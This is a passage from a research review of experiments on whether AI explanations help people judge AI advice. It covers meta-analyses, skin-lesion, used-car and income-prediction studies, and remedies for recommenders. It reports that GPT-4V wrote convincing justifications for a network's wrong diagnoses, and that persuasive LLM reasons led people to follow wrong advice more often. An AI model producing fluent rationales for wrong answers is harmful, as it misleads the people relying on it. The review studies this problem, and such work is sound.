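Many more experiments have studied AI advice in general than recommenders, and some of them test why explanations lead people to follow advice more often without getting better at judging it. Most of these experiments involve classification, where the system gives one answer, such as "overpriced" or "melanoma", and the person accepts or replaces it without comparing items on a ranked list. The results therefore apply more directly to a viewer deciding whether to watch the film at the top of her list than to a recruiter choosing among ten candidates.

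### The pooled results

Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making*, combined experiments from nine articles. They measured effects as standardised mean differences, which divide the difference between two groups' average accuracy by the spread of accuracy within the groups. People who received advice with explanations were more accurate than people without help by 0.59 (95% interval 0.39 to 0.79; 33 studies), but more accurate than people who received advice alone by only 0.07 (−0.15 to 0.30; 11 studies with 999 observations).

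If individual accuracy has a standard deviation of 11.5 percentage points, as in one of the experiments below, an effect of 0.07 standard deviations is less than one point. The interval then runs from a loss of 1.7 points to a gain of 3.5 points.

The effect also varies widely between studies. Schemmer and colleagues expect the true effect in a new study to lie between −0.59 and 0.74, so explanations may help considerably in one setting and do harm in another. The worst result came from *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020), in which Alufaisan and colleagues used data on criminal reoffending and income. AI predictions generally made people more accurate, but adding an explanation had no significant effect.

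A larger meta-analysis, *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026), found a similar result. It covers 27 articles and compares explained advice with advice alone for 7,706 participants. The additional gain from explanations was small, and studies at higher risk of bias tended to report larger gains. Attributions, counterfactuals and examples did not differ significantly in their effect, so replacing one type with another is unlikely to be enough to improve decisions.

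According to MIT Sloan, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analysed 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments and found that people and AI together did significantly worse than the better of the two alone. Combinations were more promising where people outperformed the AI. This comparison shows how rare complementary performance is, but it does not isolate the effect of explanations.

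A review of medical imaging, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, seems more favourable. Of 34 studies that examined clinicians' decisions, 23 reported a positive effect of explanations. However, this count gives a study of ten people the same weight as a study of a thousand, and it does not measure the size of the effects.

### Reasons for a prediction, a price and a diagnosis

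Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, tested whether more persuasive reasons lead to worse decisions. Their 320 participants read a table of facts about a person and judged either whether a student would pass a class or whether an adult earned more than a certain amount. Everyone saw a prediction from the language model GPT-4o, and three quarters also read its reasons, in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. Each person made 20 decisions and learned after each one whether it was right.

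The four groups did not differ significantly in accuracy (p = 0.44), but they did differ in the share of predictions they followed (p = 0.03). People followed significantly more predictions with neutral reasons than with none. In an exploratory analysis, much of the increase came from people following wrong predictions, which may be why accuracy did not improve.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* reported a slightly better result. In its experiment, 240 people judged whether the asking prices of 16 used cars were reasonable, with advice from the language model GPT-5.1 that was right 75% of the time. Explanations led people to follow right advice more often (74.6% of the time, up from 69.9%), but had no detectable effect on how often they overrode wrong advice.

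Accuracy rose by 2.9 points, or about 0.25 in the units of the meta-analyses, because right advice was three times as common as wrong advice. The group with the most information was still correct in only 66.9% of its decisions, fewer than if it had accepted every recommendation. About two thirds of all overrides replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

The third experiment, on skin diseases, appeared in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026. An earlier preprint, *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), describes it, and DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) gives the same main figures for the published version. In the first part, 623 people without medical training judged whether moles were melanomas. A neural network correctly classified 10 of the 12 images each person saw. Everyone saw its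 prediction and stated confidence, and some groups also saw a heat map of the image, similar images or written reasons from the language model GPT-4V. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with decisions made without AI.

| What the person saw | AI right | AI wrong | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| With heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
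| With similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| With written reasons | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Written reasons produced the largest gain when the AI was right (4.8 points compared with the prediction and confidence alone) and the largest loss when it was wrong (6.5 points). If people reacted the same way to a less accurate network, written reasons would do more harm than good once that network was right less than about 58% of the time.

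GPT-4V also wrote reasons for the network's wrong predictions. In one case, the network classified a harmless mole as a melanoma, and GPT-4V wrote that the two halves of the mole did not match. GPT-4V justified whatever the network had predicted, so readers could not tell that a prediction was wrong from the presence of an explanation.

The second part tested 153 primary care physicians on a harder task, naming the disease in an image. Without AI, their first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time. A prediction and its confidence raised this by 25.8 points, and written reasons raised it by 17.7, though the difference was not significant. Wrong advice hardly affected accuracy, and Xu and colleagues conclude that the physicians' expertise protected them.

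But people who diagnose only one image in nine correctly have little accuracy to lose. The AI was expected to be right for 79% of the images, yet the physicians' first diagnosis was right only about a third of the time even with its help. The physicians evidently rejected a lot of correct advice too. Better evidence for the role of expertise comes from 320 medical students, who did the same task and relied on the AI more than the physicians did, whether it was right or wrong.

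### Do people take an explanation as a sign of competence?

If giving reasons makes a system look competent, people should follow its advice more often even when the reasons are poor. The skin study, in which three dermatologists rated the explanations, supports this. When the AI was right, accuracy rose about 12 points more for people given low-quality written reasons than for people given low-quality heat maps. Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that non-experts found vague or generic explanations more convincing.

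The used-car experiment is a cleaner test. GPT-5.1 judged each price three times, from the photographs alone, from the technical details alone and from both together. Some participants saw only the combined judgement, while others saw all three. When the two separate judgements agreed, showing them raised the share of right advice that participants followed from 70.8% to 80.0%, but lowered the share of wrong advice that they overrode from 37.5% to 25.0%.

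This agreement did not indicate accuracy, because the researchers had chosen the cars so that the combined judgement was right 75% of the time whether or not the separate judgements agreed. Both separate judgements came from the same language model, which could make the same mistake in both, but people apparently treated their agreement as confirmation. When the separate judgements disagreed, showing them had no measurable effect on people's decisions.

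However, reasons that sound more confident do not always increase agreement. In the experiment by Marusich and colleagues, people followed advice less often when it came with reasons written to be extremely persuasive than with neutral ones. The extremely persuasive reasons used exaggerated and manipulative language, which some readers may have distrusted.

A recommender could benefit from the same effect without explaining anything. In a study by Shmaryahu and colleagues, film viewers rated a sentence that gave no reason almost as highly as real explanations, though these ratings don't show whether the sentence would affect their decisions.

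### Do people skip explanations when they already agree?

If Ana already wants to watch X, she has little reason to read why her service recommends it. But if X is a bad choice, that is when she most needs a warning, because she and the service are making the same mistake. People could therefore be missing errors because they skip the explanations.

There is some evidence that people skip explanations, since several participants in Radensky and colleagues' first experiment said they made little use of the local ones. But the used-car experiment did not record whether people looked at each explanation, so we cannot tell who ignored it and who read it and found it convincing.

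Two experiments made it harder to skip the explanations. Marusich and colleagues displayed them word by word and showed the answer buttons only at the end, while the used-car study kept every listing on the screen for at least 20 seconds. Neither method guarantees that people read the text, but participants did not become better at telling right advice from wrong, so skipping is unlikely to be the main reason explanations fail to raise accuracy.

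Skipping the explanation also cannot account for people agreeing more often, because an unread explanation can influence someone only by being there, which is the previous cause. A useful experiment would ask people for a first answer, record whether they open the explanation, and compare cases where their first answer matches the recommendation with cases where it does not.

### Can people check what the explanation says?

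In *In Search of Verifiability* (2023), Fok and Weld argue that explanations help when people can use them to confirm or reject an answer. They describe one group of studies in which people did better with explained advice than with advice alone, but no better than the AI alone. It is unclear whether the explanations improved these people's reasoning or convinced them to trust the AI blindly. In another group, explanations sometimes led to complementary performance, where people and the AI together did better than either alone.

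Suppose a system recommends a candidate for a warehouse job, and the explanation is that she has a forklift licence, listed on page 2 of her CV. The recruiter can look at page 2 and, if the licence has expired, find a mistake he might otherwise have missed. If the explanation were only a weight for "work history", he could not check it this way.

People may also find the facts in an explanation easy to check without knowing whether the advice is right. A buyer can confirm from a photograph that a car has a scratch, but she still has to judge whether the scratch makes the asking price unreasonable. If she could do that reliably, she would hardly need the advice. This may be why explanations in the used-car experiment did not make mistakes easier to notice, even though some mentioned details that participants could see.

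Checking an explanation also requires knowledge of the subject. In the skin study, the written reasons rarely mentioned signs that were absent from the image, but they often relied on features that were only partly present or hard to make out. Someone without training can only accept the description of a border as "irregular", but a physician can compare it with other cases she has seen.

This is the most convincing of the four causes because it explains both the failures and some of the successes. It is also a problem for explanations of deep recommenders. "Because you watched A and B" lets Ana check whether she watched and liked those films, but gives her nothing to check about X.

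### Do explanations change how people weigh evidence?

An explanation may also influence people beyond the case it describes. Haag summarises an experiment by Bauer and colleagues (2023) in which explanations strongly changed how people weighed the available information and how they thought the task worked (their mental models). These changes led to biased decisions and lower performance.

For example, a recruiter who sees twenty explanations that all emphasise years of experience may start to give experience more weight herself, even for candidates on whom the system has given no advice. This would help her if the system's emphasis were right, but if it reflected an old preference in the hiring records, she would carry that preference into her own decisions.

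Explanations can also distract people from the case they are judging. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* cites work by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, who found that showing people how a model reached its prediction could make them less likely to notice large errors. Participants concentrated on the model's reasoning and overlooked what was unusual about the case.

The usual experiment measures only decisions made with advice, so it would miss part of this effect. To detect the rest, researchers would have to take the recommender away and test whether people who had seen explanations judged new cases differently from people who had seen only recommendations.

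### Where explanations helped

The largest reported gain comes from experts looking for visible faults. Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, gave factory workers and radiologists an AI's prediction either alone or with a heat map. In the factory task, the median error rate was five times lower with the heat map. This is a relative measure, and a fall from 10% to 2% would matter more in practice than one from 1% to 0.2%. But the comparison is the right one, because both groups had advice from an AI.

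A heat map shows a worker where to look, and she can then see for herself whether the marked spot contains a defect. In the skin study, adding heat maps to the prediction and confidence changed lay people's accuracy by less than one point. They could find the marked area, but they did not know what a melanoma looks like. The two studies used different tasks, so this comparison is only suggestive.

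Dermatologists may benefit in the same way as the factory workers. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, they saw text and marked image regions alongside the classification, and their trust and confidence rose compared with conventional AI. That alone would be weak evidence of better judgement, but the later *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025) also reports an improvement in accuracy.

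A field experiment on microloans also found a benefit where decision-makers had rich information about the applicants, which gave them more to compare an explanation against. Participants in Srivastava and Feigh's simulated Mars landings could likewise check the computer's sentence against the charts it pointed to.

An explanation may help experts judge when they are right, even when it does not make them more accurate. In the skin study, the correlation between physicians' confidence and their accuracy was 0.49 with written reasons, compared with 0.08 without AI. This could be valuable in a clinic, where an unsure physician can ask a colleague. Among lay people, written reasons weakened the link between confidence and accuracy when the AI was wrong.

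### Answering before seeing the advice

One remedy is to make people decide for themselves first. In an early experiment, Buçinca and colleagues (2021) found that forcing people to think reduces overreliance but takes more effort (summarised in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*).

Xu and colleagues randomly assigned people either to diagnose each image alone and then revise their answer with AI, or to see the AI's advice immediately and then reconsider with the advice hidden. Final accuracy did not differ significantly between the two orders for lay people (p = 0.65) or physicians (p = 0.57).

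The case for answering before seeing the AI's advice rests on another measure, the share of participants who were "deferential", which Xu and colleagues define as never being right when the AI was wrong. This share was higher in most groups that saw the advice first, by an average of 8.4 points among lay people, but the difference was not significant after adjustment for other characteristics. The label is also doubtful, because each lay participant saw only two wrong predictions, and someone who ignored the AI but misjudged both images would count as deferential. Xu and colleagues claim "clear evidence" for answering first, but their results are weaker than that.

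Answering first may even make people hold on to bad answers. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, participants answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, then saw an explanation. Their accuracy was 37.0% alone, 49.8% with the AI's answer and 48.8% with the explanation, although they knew the AI had been right about 76% of the time. Their confidence rose over the three stages, although the explanation did not improve accuracy. The study had only about 27 participants, judging by its test statistics, and everyone answered first, so it cannot show whether doing so made them reluctant to switch.

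Choosing before seeing a recommender's suggestions is practical only when there are few options. A recruiter can rank five applicants before she sees the system's ranking. Ana cannot pick a film from a catalogue of thousands without the recommender's help, but she could rate the trailer for X before reading why the service chose it. Schellingerhout and colleagues, who studied job matching, and Balog and colleagues, who studied films, did not test whether it matters if people judge before or after seeing the system's output.

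### Explaining why this and not that

A contrastive explanation says why the system prefers one option to another, which is closer to what a person choosing between two candidates wants to know. The title of a 2024 paper, mentioned earlier for its measure of how connected people feel to an AI, states the main claim for this approach, that contrastive explanations that anticipate human misconceptions can improve decision-making skills. Better skills would be a more lasting benefit than following good advice, because people keep them when the system is absent or wrong.

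However, more detail about a disagreement does not always help. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* cites work by Reingold and colleagues in which a simple signal showed that models disagreed, and adding an explanation for each model could increase overreliance. Two separate arguments may give the reader more to read without helping them decide which one to believe.

Researchers have adapted this remedy to recommenders, as in Yu's comparisons of headphones. How useful such a comparison is still depends on whether the service picks an alternative that the person would seriously consider.

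### Giving reasons for and against

An explanation that lists only supporting facts justifies a decision the system has already made. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* cites Tim Miller's proposal to treat explanations instead as evidence for the person to weigh. For a candidate, this could mean showing both that she has relevant experience and that she lacks a required certificate.

The film experiment by Balog and colleagues is the closest test with a recommender. Balanced explanations, which gave good and bad points from customer reviews, did not push people towards the top recommendation, but the study could not show whether these explanations helped anyone find a better film.

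An explanation faithful to the recommender would instead show which past actions raised the score and which lowered it, as OKRA separates the evidence for and against a job match. People could still misread it, because "You watched D" may lower X's score in the network without being a reason for Ana to avoid X.

*Adjust for Trust* (2025) suggests giving supporting reasons when a person's trust in the system is low, but not every time when she already trusts it. Its hypothesis is that a person with low trust will examine the reasons critically and reject good advice less often. A recommender would need a reliable way to estimate trust from one decision to the next. Skipping a film may not indicate low trust, because the film may simply not suit the viewer's mood.

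### Stating how sure the system is

A signal can help people override a system's mistakes only if it differs between right and wrong advice. Suppose a system is right 95% of the time in half of its cases and 55% of the time in the other half, while a recruiter working alone is right 65% of the time in both. If she accepts all of the system's advice, she is right 75% of the time. If she knows which half each case belongs to, she can accept the advice in the first half and decide the second herself, which makes her right 80% of the time. Reasons that are equally fluent in both halves would not help her tell which half a case belongs to.

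Experiments partly support the idea. Marusich and colleagues report that, in their 2024 work, people made better decisions when shown a model's uncertainty than when shown its prediction alone. They also cite a 2025 test by Bo and colleagues, in which permanent disclaimers tended to improve appropriate reliance on language models. Other interventions, such as highlighting uncertain passages, reduced overreliance but took people more time.

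Showing people a model's confidence does not by itself stop them from following wrong advice. Every lay participant in the skin study saw the network's confidence, but wrong predictions still lowered their accuracy by at least 14.6 points. The nurses in Rollwagen and colleagues' study often misread the shaded bands around a neural network's forecasts. In Cau and Spano's hiring and loan tasks, people followed correct advice much more often when the stated confidence was high, but this helps only if the model makes fewer mistakes when its confidence is high.

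A deep recommender's scores only have to rank items, such as putting X above Y. They are not statements of confidence, so X's score of 0.80 does not mean that Ana has an 80% chance of liking it. To turn scores into probabilities, a service would have to group past recommendations by score and count how many in each group suited people. It would learn mostly about items that people accepted, so the probabilities could be accurate for those items and badly wrong for the rest.
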